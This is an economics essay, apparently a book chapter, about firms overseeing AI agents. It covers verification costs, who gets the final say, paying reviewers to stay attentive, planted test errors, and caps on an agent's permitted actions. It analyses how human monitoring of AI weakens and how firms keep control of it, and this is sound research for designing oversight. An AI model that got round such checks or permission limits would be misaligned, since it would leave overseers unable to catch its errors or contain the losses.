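Behaviour can change abruptly because each delegated task brings the worker the same net gain or loss, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too. On the model's scale of checking ability, a faster worker, for whom the task takes only 1 point of effort, does everything by hand up to about 0.35. Just above that, the worker delegates everything and checks hard enough to catch 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate falls from 75% to 74%, and the firm's payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.0. Training that moves the worker just past this threshold therefore makes the firm slightly worse off, though more training would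 reverse that.

A better AI can hurt the firm in the same way. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a fast worker who is poor at checking switches from working by hand to delegating without checking. The firm's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2 because the work now succeeds 70% of the time instead of 75%.

The jump is abrupt partly because of the model's assumptions. When Huang and colleagues make each additional delegated task more of a nuisance than the last, workers delegate some tasks and keep others, and the change becomes gradual. The firm can still lose. The numbers are chosen to illustrate the model, and the evidence behind it is thin. One clinician who read 38 X-ray cases was right on 17 alone and 15 with the AI, and took about a third less time with it. That fits the model, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues don't present the data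 as a test.

The refund desk can pay $2 for a check that the reviewer doesn't do. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding checking effort reduces the range of workers who leave the firm worse off, provided the firm can observe that effort. Time on screen is a poor measure because a reviewer can leave a case open without working on it. Counting how many planted errors each reviewer finds would be harder to game.

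### Is checking becoming the scarce input?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes work cheap, the capacity to verify it will limit how much the economy gains. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

checker's wage × time until the result shows ÷ checker's experience.

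Computing power can grow very quickly, but human time and experience can't. Experience may even shrink, because AI takes over the junior work that would have trained future checkers. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to verify. Firms will deploy AI on these tasks anyway if other people bear part of the losses.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, gives this argument some support. It compared AI models with experienced professionals on tasks that took the professionals 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. But reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and the researchers assumed that the expert would redo the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5's work was not rated better than the professional's. With reviewing and redoing included, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times faster than working without it.

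Less of newer models' work has to be redone, so review takes up a larger share of the remaining human time. Lijo points out that even an instant and flawless model would make the work only 3.7 times faster if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. But the 109 minutes came from graders seeing a task for the first time, so a manager who knows the work might be quicker.

Reviewers outside firms are already struggling with volume. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to a leading AI conference, which found that at least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. The paper also reports that AI produced about 20% of the security reports submitted in 2025 to cURL, an open-source software project, and that the share of all reports that were valid fell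 to roughly 5%.

Whether checking becomes scarce in a particular firm depends on how long each claim takes to check as well as how many claims there are. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives a formula in which the share of claims that reviewers can check equals their capacity divided by the product of the number of claims and the time each takes to check. If an AI agent produces ten times as many proposals but each takes a tenth as long to check, the share stays the same.

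AI can reduce the amount of checking that people have to do. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested an AI filter on difficult mathematics problems. The filter cut the number of wrong solutions that people had to review by an average of 46% compared with filters based on voting, while rejecting no more than about 5% of the correct ones. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI it checks, which is a reason to test the filter on known errors.

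Their argument is also partly true by definition. Once people can measure a check, as with an automated software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution, so "verification" covers only the checks that nobody has yet made cheap. In their formula, the cost of verification also rises in proportion to how long the result takes to appear. If a refund error shows up in a week and a bad supplier in two years, verifying the supplier costs 104 times as much, other things equal. They justify this by saying that the checker stays responsible until the result is known. A firm can often shorten the wait, though, for example by ordering a trial batch.

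A firm doesn't have to check every case forever. If a refund error costs $1,000, a $2 check that catches 30% of errors pays for itself only when the AI agent errs in more than 0.67% of cases. By Lijo's rule, about 450 thorough audits without a single error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.67%. The number of audits is the same whether the firm handles 10,000 refunds a year or a million, but the firm has to repeat them when the vendor changes the model.

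Sampling works less well within one large piece of work. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) shows that passing a spot check is least informative when errors are sparse. If a supplier report makes 100 claims and 20 are false, checking ten at random will find at least one false claim about 90% of the time. If only one is false, the same check will miss it 90% of the time, and the missed claim may be an important one, such as whether the supplier is solvent.

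Verification is therefore most likely to be the scarce input for decisions that are unlike earlier ones and whose results take years to appear, such as choosing a sole supplier or entering a new market. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where checking time depends on the novelty of the work, the available evidence, the checker's expertise and the stakes. Refunds, by contrast, are numerous and similar, and mistakes surface quickly. A refund desk may be short of reviewers this month, but it can measure error rates and use them to reduce the amount of checking it needs.

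### How to estimate the numbers

| Number | How to estimate it | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a person's decision | Time a sample of cases and multiply by the full hourly cost of staff | The firm leaves out interruptions and questions to colleagues |
| Error rates | Take a blind sample of past cases, from people as well as the AI agent | The firm tests the AI agent but assumes its people are right |
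| Share of errors that checks catch | Plant known errors in the normal queue | The planted errors are too obvious |
| Correct decisions that checkers spoil | Review a sample of the cases they changed | Nobody counts these |
| Cost of an error | Follow past errors until the firm has settled them | The firm uses the refund amount |

A small sample can lead to the wrong choice. If reviewers find ten errors in 200 of the AI agent's cases, the best estimate of its error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 9%. At 2.5%, the AI agent is cheaper than the person at every L. At 9%, the person is cheapest whenever an error costs more than $65. With 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the range narrows to roughly 3.7% to 6.5%.

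While the estimate is uncertain, it is safer to assume the AI agent is worse than it looks. In Lijo's five-minute example, if an agent errs in more than about 8.5% of cases, believing it is ten times better than it is wastes 33.5 minutes per case, mostly on sorting out missed errors. Believing it is ten times worse wastes about seven minutes on unnecessary checks.

Planted errors should resemble the AI agent's real ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures that belonged to the wrong company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of error. A refund desk that plants only claims with missing photographs will learn little about how well its reviewers spot doctored photographs.

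The cost of an error is the hardest number to estimate, but the firm may only need to know whether it is above or below a threshold. Lijo applies this reasoning to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants who also received a prompting overview finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without AI, but their rate of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. Using the AI therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct. A manager who doesn't know whether a correction takes three hours or three days can still conclude that the AI didn't save time, because both are longer than 47 minutes.

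### When a few cases cause most of the losses

An average can obscure the cases that matter most. Suppose the AI agent makes 500 errors in 10,000 refunds. 499 of them cost $40 each, and one costs $50,000 because the agent refunds a wholesale customer's entire annual order. The average error costs $140, just above the $133 threshold, so checking every refund is worthwhile under the earlier calculation. The checks would cost $20,000 and save about $21,000 on average.

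But if only 100 of the 10,000 refunds are for wholesale customers, checking just those costs $200 and saves $15,000 on average. Checking the other 9,900 would cost $19,800 and save about $6,000, so the firm should leave them unchecked. It could even be worth spending $100 to check each wholesale refund if the check caught 90% of errors.

The firm may never see the expensive error in its data. A random sample of 200 of these refunds has only a 2% chance of including it. The other 98% of the time, the firm estimates from the sample that errors cost $40 each and concludes that the AI agent can handle everything alone, including wholesale customers. The firm can reduce this risk by sampling wholesale cases at a higher rate than other cases and by recording near misses.

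The GDPval savings estimates also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Graders rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 failed on 61% of tasks, about 1.8% of all tasks ended in a catastrophic failure. Using its work without review would have saved about $360 per task, so an average loss of around $20,000 per catastrophic failure would have cancelled the saving.

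The firm can't tell from past errors alone how large such a loss might be. It also needs to estimate the cost of the worst single action the AI agent's permissions allow. For a refund agent without a spending cap, that cost may be everything in the account.

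## Decide who has the final say when people must stay attentive

When a person and an AI agent both work on a decision, the firm has to settle whose choice stands if they disagree. This affects how much effort the person makes, which the firm ignores if it simply gives the final say to whoever is right more often. A buyer has much less reason to research the market if software usually overrules their choice of supplier than if that choice will stand.

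In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) built this into the Aghion–Tirole model by having an AI, rather than a boss, investigate for the firm. With probability E, the AI learns what every option is worth, at no extra cost, and picks the firm's favourite. The person learns the same with probability e, and can raise e only by working harder. As before, B and b are what the firm and the person each gain from their own favourite option, and α and β are the shares of those gains they get when the other's favourite goes ahead.

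| Final say | Firm's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Person | eαB + (1 − e)EB | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − cost of e |
| AI | EB + (1 − E)eαB | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of e |

When a person has the final say, they decide whenever they know the answer, and the AI decides the rest. When the AI has the final say, the person decides only if the AI doesn't have the answer.

The person works harder until the added burden of one more point of e equals its benefit. As in the original model, that benefit is (1 − βE)b when the person has the final say and (1 − E)b when the AI does, so the person never works harder with the AI in charge. A better AI reduces the person's effort under both arrangements.

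Call the person's effort e_H when the person has the final say and e_A when the AI has it. Under either arrangement, the firm's payoff is EB, which the AI would deliver alone, plus the difference the person makes. That difference is negative if the person has the final say and E is larger than α. The firm only has to compare the two differences. The AI should have the final say if

α(1 − E) × e_A ≥ (α − E) × e_H.

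If E is at least as large as α, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the AI should be in charge no matter how hard the person would work.

### A worked case

Suppose B and b are 1, α is 0.9, β is 0.5, and effort e lowers the person's payoff by e²/2. The person then chooses e = 1 − 0.5E if they have the final say and e = 1 − E if they don't.

| How often the AI knows (E) | Effort, person in charge | Firm gets | Effort, AI in charge | Firm gets |
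|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 0.90 | n/a | n/a |
| 0.25 | 88% | 0.82 | 75% | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.725 |
| 0.75 | 63% | 0.84 | 25% | 0.81 |
| 0.875 | 56% | 0.889 | 12.5% | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 53% | 0.92 | 5% | 0.95 |

An AI that finds the answer half the time makes this firm worse off, whoever has the final say. The AI should have the final say once E reaches 0.875, but at that point the firm still gets less than the 0.9 it had without any AI. The firm does better with the AI than without it only when E is above about 0.889.

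The working paper also offers a shortcut for this type of effort cost, but it has the ratio of the two efforts upside down. The shortcut puts the AI in charge whenever αβ is no more than 1, which is always true. At E = 0.5, a firm that followed it would get 0.725 instead of 0.80. The effort conditions themselves are correct. With a cost of e²/2, and α larger than β, they put the AI in charge when

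E ≥ (2α − αβ − 1) ÷ (α − β).

This threshold is very sensitive to α. If the person's favourite is worth 0.7 to the firm instead of 0.9, the threshold falls from 0.875 to 0.25.

The AI does so much harm in this example because the person did an excellent job without it. If effort costs e² instead, a person working alone investigates only half the cases and the firm's payoff is 0.45. Adding an AI with E at 0.5 raises that payoff to 0.65 with the person in charge. The threshold for handing over the final say is still 0.875, because both efforts have halved.

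The example also depends on the person disliking the AI's choices. If β is 1, the person is as happy with the firm's favourite as with their own and works equally hard under either arrangement. The AI should then have the final say. Many reviewers are probably close to this case. A clerk who doesn't care which customers get refunds won't look harder at a claim just because they have the final say.

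People also choose how much effort to make based on how good they think the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how workers' misjudgments of an AI's ability affect their effort, and therefore whether a better AI improves the joint result. In the worked case with the AI in charge, suppose E is 0.5 but the person thinks it is 0.8. The person's effort then drops from 50% to 20%, and the firm gets 0.59 instead of 0.725.

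Much of the loss arises because the person in the model decides how hard to work before finding out whether the AI has an answer. Suppose instead that the AI goes first and hands the person only the cases it can't answer. With E at 0.5, the person investigates those cases fully, and the firm gets 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95. That is better than either arrangement in the table at the same E, and better than having no AI. It works only if the AI can tell when it doesn't know the answer, which the model assumes.

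### Why a firm might want a worse AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types by who has the final say and whether the firm gains from improving the AI.

| Final say | A better AI helps | A worse AI can help |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Person | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is good enough that the person's effort hardly matters. Augmentation AI is weaker and helps a person whose interests are close to the firm's and whose effort doesn't drop much as the AI improves.

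An unreliable AI is one that the firm keeps below its technical best so that people stay alert. In the worked case, this is never the firm's best choice, because its payoff first falls and then rises as E increases. The firm does best with either no AI or the best one available. An unreliable AI can be the better choice if attention is all-or-nothing. Suppose the AI has the final say, and the person can find every answer by paying attention, which takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.25. If the AI knows 80% of the answers, attention gains the person only 0.2, so the person stops looking and the firm gets 0.80. If the AI knows 70%, attention gains the person 0.3, which is worth the effort, and the firm gets 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.97.

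The firm could get the same result from the better AI by withholding one in eight of its answers. But if the AI can point out the 20% of cases it can't answer, the person will investigate those, and the firm gets 0.98 without withholding anything.

When a person has the final say, an antagonistic AI can motivate them to investigate by choosing an option bad enough for them that they want to avoid it. In the version of the model where effort e lowers the person's payoff by e² and E is 0.5, an AI that picks an option worth 0.9 to the firm and nothing to the person raises effort from 37.5% to 50% and the firm's payoff from 0.65 to 0.675. The gain is small, and the model assumes that the person never quits.

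A firm can also antagonize people by accident. Miller (2020) reports Athey's example of hiring managers who prefer applicants who look like them. An AI trained on their past choices would copy the bias and keep them happy. An unbiased AI would recommend other applicants, and the managers might then read every application so they could argue for their favourites. If the firm let the AI overrule them, they would have less reason to read the applications.

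### Paying people to look

If reviewers don't care which option wins, the firm has to pay them to stay attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found in 2025 that this gets more expensive as the AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a reviewer wants an extra $1 to check a case carefully, and a careful check catches half of the AI's errors. The firm can't see how carefully anyone checks, so it pays a bonus for each case that turns out right. A careful check raises the chance of a right answer by only half the AI's error rate. For the reviewer to check carefully, the bonus multiplied by that increase must be at least $1.

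| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per right answer | Average bonus cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $19 |
| 1% | $200 | $199 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $1,999 |

The firm pays so much because nearly every case turns out right, whether or not anyone checked it. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that the cost of such a bonus grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. The expected cost of more elaborate schemes, such as a prize for a month without errors, also rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero if pay depends only on how many answers are right. The proof assumes that the firm can't fine people. A $200 fine for each missed error would give the same incentive as the $200 bonus at far lower cost, but few reviewers would accept such a contract.

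A firm that can't afford to keep people attentive has unattractive choices. It can delay adopting the better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research.

The same summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the bonus example, suppose the AI errs in 1% of cases, and all the errors are among the 10% of cases that involve foreign invoices. The error rate on those cases is 10%, so a $20 bonus is enough, and the firm pays it only on them. The average cost across all cases falls from $199 to $1.90. But people need to know where the AI is weak. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task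 as a separate skill from reviewing its output, and gives the example of a radiologist who knows which conditions the AI reads well.

### Pay for errors found, or plant some

The firm could pay for each error found instead of each right answer. At an error rate of 1%, the bonus still has to be $200, but a careful reviewer earns it on only one case in 200, so the firm pays an average of $1 per case. To pay this way, the firm needs a record of the AI's original answer, which it usually has.

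This bonus scheme gets harder to run as errors become rarer. At an error rate of 0.01%, the bonus is $20,000, and a reviewer who checks 100 cases a day earns it about once every 200 working days. Most people would want extra pay for taking that gamble. Some would give up looking, and others might be tempted to report errors in correct work, so someone would have to check every claimed error.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in the queue and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and a careful check catches half of them, a $40 bonus is enough to keep reviewers attentive, at an average cost of $1 per case. The bonus and its cost stay the same as the AI improves, because the firm chooses how often planted errors appear.

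In the model, the reviewer's effort depends on the share of planted cases and the size of the bonus. Doubling the share has the same effect as doubling the value of the bonus to the reviewer, so a firm can plant fewer errors if it pays a larger bonus for each. Planting more errors gives reviewers steadier feedback but takes up more of their time. At 5%, a team that checks 1,000 cases a day reviews 50 planted cases that have no value in themselves.

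The firm can make planted errors by altering correct AI output or by reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered output is easy to produce in bulk but may look artificial. Real mistakes look authentic, but they may be scarce, and a reviewer might remember them. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two.

If an AI agent takes actions itself, the firm also has to stop or reverse the effects of planted cases. When a reviewer approves a planted $5,000 refund, for example, the payment system has to block the payment, and someone has to correct any record or customer message that the case changed.

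Yin and colleagues tested the idea on survey and protein data. Combining planted errors with a smarter choice of which items to label cut the budget needed to estimate a statistic to a given precision by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. But they assumed a formula for how people respond to the bonus instead of observing real reviewers, so the tests don't show how well planted errors work on people.

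Research on employees, summarized in a digest by SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, found that holding people accountable for outcomes tends to reduce errors more than holding them accountable for following procedures, since people can follow every procedure and assume that the AI did the rest. When the AI is rarely wrong, though, a careless reviewer's outcomes look almost as good as a careful one's unless the organization plants errors for reviewers to catch.

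### Recruiters with good and bad AI

The best-known experiment on inattention among people working with AI dates from 2022, before most firms had used generative AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how well each candidate had done. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

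Some recruiters worked alone. The others got recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and were told in the instructions how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table shows approximate results for the other 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Seconds per application | Followed the AI | Recruiter was right |
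|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | n/a | 72% |
| 75% | 30 | 53% | 75% |
| 85% | 19 | 74% | 74% |
| Over 99% | 19 | 85% | 85% |

In this study, recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, although the difference could be chance. People usually cite the study as proof that a good AI makes people worse at their jobs. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book that wrongly says the recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none.

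The gap between the two imperfect AIs is also uncertain. Recruiters with the weaker one were correct about one percentage point more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also did better on a ten-point score that took their confidence into account, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant. The clearest result is that the weaker AI made recruiters spend about ten seconds longer on each application. With the better AI, they took about as long as with no AI, so it didn't seem to make them less attentive.

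The last two rows are relevant to a firm choosing who has the final say. Recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right about ten percentage points more often if they had always followed it. Those with the nearly perfect AI overruled it in about 15% of cases, even though their instructions told them how accurate it was, and they were almost always wrong to do so. Paying them to look harder might have reduced these mistakes or encouraged more of them.

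### Fact-checkers and a confident AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a larger and more recent experiment that compared ways of dividing the work. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer, with a chance of a further $20 for accurate probability estimates. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

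In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's figure. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its figure was 50%. They were more accurate than the AI when its figure was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI's figure was no better than a guess. Outside that range, they would have done better by following the AI.

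Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design several arrangements and tested them on 2,000 other people. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the AI settled alone, which count as zero.

| Arrangement | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People decide everything without seeing the AI's figure | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
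| People decide everything and see the AI's figure | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its figure | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing its figure | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Splitting the cases gave the best accuracy and took less than half the human time. In this arrangement, which also gave the firm 0.95 in the worked case, the AI goes first and leaves people the cases it can't settle. Compared with letting the AI decide everything, splitting the cases (the last row) produces 14 more right answers per 1,000 statements for about 4.4 hours of work, or 19 minutes per extra right answer. At $40 an hour, that is worthwhile if an error costs more than about $13.

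People put in less effort when they could see the AI's figure, but their own judgment, before they combined it with the AI's, was about as accurate as when the figure was hidden. It got noticeably worse only on statements that the AI rated as probably false. People's overconfidence in their own judgment was a bigger problem. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting it would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. A firm with reviewers like these would gain more from showing them how often their overrides are wrong than from telling them to trust the AI.

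Professionals may make a different mistake, which is to give the AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance for this reason. The radiologists did perform better when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked. People therefore had something to add, but a firm shouldn't assume that they will combine what they know well with the AI's answer.

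The fact-checking study also estimates accuracy with a much better AI. On a sample of 5,000 statements, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access was right 86.4% of the time alone. If people made every decision after seeing its figure, estimated accuracy would be 83.0%. The best split would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but it would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's figures as they did to GPT-4o's. The new model may also be more accurate than measured, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined involved statements with a wrong or ambiguous label.

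Neither experiment settles how serious the contracting paradox is. Most of the AI systems were wrong in 15% to 27% of cases, so a careful person had plenty of errors to find. The paradox is about AI that errs once in a hundred or a thousand cases. Only the recruiters' nearly perfect AI came near that level, and people interfered with it too much. Reviewers who see thousands of correct proposals over several months may still stop looking, but a one-hour session can't test that.

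### Choosing a remedy

Hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own is a popular way to keep people thinking. This makes sense for a small sample, because it shows what reviewers would decide alone, but it is harder to justify for every case. Fact-checkers who never saw the AI's figure took longer and were right less often than those who did. Agarwal and colleagues did not test showing the figure afterwards, but they calculated that the best possible combination of the two judgments would be 75.3% accurate, barely above the 74.9% from splitting the cases. An independent first opinion is more likely to be worth the time on a few expensive decisions, such as choosing a sole supplier, where the AI's suggestion could stop people from considering other options.

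When people handle only the cases that the AI isn't confident about, hiding its answer barely affects accuracy. The last two rows of the fact-checking table differ by 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. The version that hid the AI's answer also took less human time overall, at least partly because it left fewer statements to people. A firm can send these cases to reviewers as ordinary work, with no AI proposal to rubber-stamp.

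Full automation avoids the problem of inattentive reviewers by removing them. It suits decisions where the AI alone does at least as well as the AI with a reviewer and no single error could be ruinous. A firm that keeps a reviewer here may pay for a check that makes decisions worse, as the recruiters' overrides did. Automation is a poor choice when errors are rare but very expensive, because even a small chance of catching one can justify paying a reviewer. Planted errors are most useful for these decisions and for those that the law requires a person to make. A California health insurer can't let software deny treatment as unnecessary, but it can add old cases containing known mistakes to its doctors' queue and see whether the doctors catch them.

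To find out which remedy fits, the firm can copy the first stage of the fact-checking study. The firm shows reviewers the AI's confidence on a few thousand cases, establishes the right answers later, and compares the reviewers' accuracy with the AI's at each level of confidence. Suppose the refund agent is right in 95% of the cases where it is 95% confident, but reviewers who see its proposal are right in only 91%. The agent should have the final say in those cases, unless an error would be unusually expensive. If reviewers are right 75% of the time when the agent is 60% confident, they should decide those cases. In the fact-checking study, predictions made this way came within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy for every arrangement tested. The method depends on the AI's confidence being accurate, so the firm has to calibrate it first.

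## Set the range within which the AI agent may act alone

Even when an AI agent should have the final say on a case, it may have too many actions open to it. A refund agent that reads claims well could still pay $1,400 for a $140 blender, or send the right amount to the wrong account. Bonuses don't work on an AI agent, but the firm can restrict which actions it may take.

The economist Bengt Holmström (not the Holmström who described the billing-support system) introduced this problem in 1977. A delegate knows more about the case than the principal but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay for good choices and can only decide which actions to allow, then let the delegate pick one. According to *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), Holmström proved that a best set of permitted actions exists but did not work out what it looks like. Later economists worked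 out the form of that set.

### The best cap in the standard case

Suppose a travel company's AI agent awards goodwill credits to unhappy customers. The right credit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, depending on details that only the agent has read, and the agent always aims $100 too high. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is $1,000, the agent's bias (d) is 0.1. The loss is the squared difference between the credit awarded and the right credit, so a $200 error is four times as bad as a $100 error.

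If the agent has full freedom, every credit is 0.1 too high and the loss is 0.1², or 0.0100. If the company allows only one amount, the best choice is $500, which leaves an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083.

The best cap is 1 − d, which is $900 here. The agent reaches it whenever the right credit is above $800. In those cases the right credit averages $900, so the cap is too low as often as it is too high. A cap of $850 would be too strict, because the agent would reach it whenever the right credit was above $750, and the right credit in those cases would average $875.

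With the $900 cap, 80% of credits are still 0.1 too high. In the other 20%, the error is spread evenly between 0.1 too low and 0.1 too high, and its square averages 0.0033. The expected loss is (0.8 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.0033), or 0.0087. For any d up to 0.5, the expected loss is d² − (4/3)d³.

| Bias (d) | Full freedom | Best cap | Best advice | One fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
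| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At d = 0.3, an unrestricted agent does worse than giving every customer $500, but an agent with a $700 cap does much better than either. The unrestricted agent does better than the fixed $500 only when d is below about 0.29. The capped agent does better until d reaches 0.5, when the cap has fallen to $500 and the agent gives every customer that amount.

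### When a simple cap is enough

The permitted range can have gaps. For example, the company could allow credits up to $300 and above $700 but nothing in between, or allow only a short list of amounts. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a range without gaps is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

Their earlier paper shows that a cap is best if the following sum keeps rising as the level of action rises: the share of cases in which the right action is at or below that level, plus d times the density of cases at that level. This condition holds when the right action is spread evenly. It also holds for any distribution with a single peak if the cases vary enough compared with the bias.

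The condition can fail if most cases are small. Suppose the right credits average about $150 and follow an exponential distribution, with many near zero and steadily fewer at higher amounts. A cap is then best if the agent overshoots by less than about $150. With a larger overshoot, the company should give everyone the same credit, because relying on the agent would lose more money by overpaying the small cases than it would gain by getting the large ones roughly right.

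The company doesn't need to know the distribution to adjust its cap. In Alonso and Matouschek's solution, the cap equals the average of the right actions in the cases where the agent reaches it. The company can take 50 cases in which the agent gave the maximum of $900 and have people work out the right credit for each. If the average is $940, the cap is too low, and if it is $860, the cap is too high. After changing the cap, the company should take a new sample, because the agent will reach the new cap in a different set of cases.

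Firms have long set limits like this for people. Alonso and Matouschek note that some firms let division managers approve investments up to a certain size, while their superiors decide on larger ones. Others let managers decide on investments that affect a division's daily operation, but not on those that affect the future of the whole firm.

A cap on a human delegate works only if the boss accepts the choices below it. If the boss cuts every proposal by $100, the delegate will soon ask for more. Alonso and Matouschek find that a boss who can't credibly promise to tolerate the delegate's bias should offer a short menu of options instead. Their example is a dean who lets a department hire either two junior professors or one senior professor, but not three juniors, even in a year with excellent junior candidates.

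### Asking for advice instead

The company could also keep the decision and ask the delegate for advice. In the standard model this works badly, because a delegate who expects the company to correct for bias will exaggerate. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that the delegate can credibly convey only a rough idea of the right action.

When d is 0.1, a delegate can credibly tell the company only whether the right credit is above or below $300. The company then pays $650 if it is above and $150 if it is below. If the right credit is exactly $300, the delegate would like $400, which is equally far from both payments, so the delegate gains nothing by lying. The average loss is 0.031, more than three times the loss under full freedom. If d is 0.25 or more, advice is worthless and the company goes back to paying everyone $500.

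Wouter Dessein used this model in 2002 to compare advice with full delegation. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) summarizes his result that full delegation is better when the principal knows the delegate's bias and the bias is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. In the standard case, full delegation beats advice until d is about 0.29. A cap beats both until d reaches 0.5, after which the firm may as well use a fixed rule. Advice compares worst with full delegation when the bias is tiny. At d = 0.01, the loss under advice is about 0.0033, which is 33 times the loss under full delegation.

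Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that asking for advice can work better than delegating if the principal has some information too, if the delegate isn't fully informed, or if the size of the conflict depends on something only the delegate knows. They tested the last case in a laboratory experiment with 466 participants, who played managers and workers. Each manager had three projects to choose from, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of the situations, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, projects A, B and C earned the manager 120, 80 and 10 points, and the worker 10, 80 and 120.

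A manager who delegated could forbid some of the projects. If the conflict arose 40% of the time, the manager would earn an average of 60 points by giving the worker full freedom, 64 by allowing only project A, and 70 by forbidding only project C.

| How often interests conflict | Projects the manager should allow | Projects managers allowed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.9 |
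| 60% | 1 | 1.7 |

Managers set tighter limits as conflicts of interest became more common, but they left workers too much freedom when conflicts were most common. Many managers kept the decision and asked workers for advice. This was fairly reasonable, because workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and misled managers mainly when their interests conflicted.

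Advice from an AI agent may be better still. If the agent reliably aims $100 too high and doesn't exaggerate to offset a correction, the company can use ordinary software to subtract $100 from every proposal, which cuts the loss to zero without a reviewer. Dessein's argument for delegating is therefore weaker for AI agents than for people. The better reason to let an AI agent act alone is usually the cost of a reviewer's time, as with the $2 check in the refund example. The correction stops working if the agent's bias varies from case to case, or if the vendor changes that bias by retraining the agent on the corrected results.

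### Turning the range into limits

A real permitted range has several dimensions. For the refund desk, it might include these limits:

| Limit | Example | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per action | No refund above $200 | A misplaced decimal point that turns $95 into $9,500 | Many small overpayments |
| Allowed counterparties | Refunds go only to the card that paid | Payments to a stranger's account | False claims by real customers |
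| Reversible actions only | The agent may schedule a refund, which leaves the firm 24 hours later | Errors that someone notices within a day | Errors that surface later |
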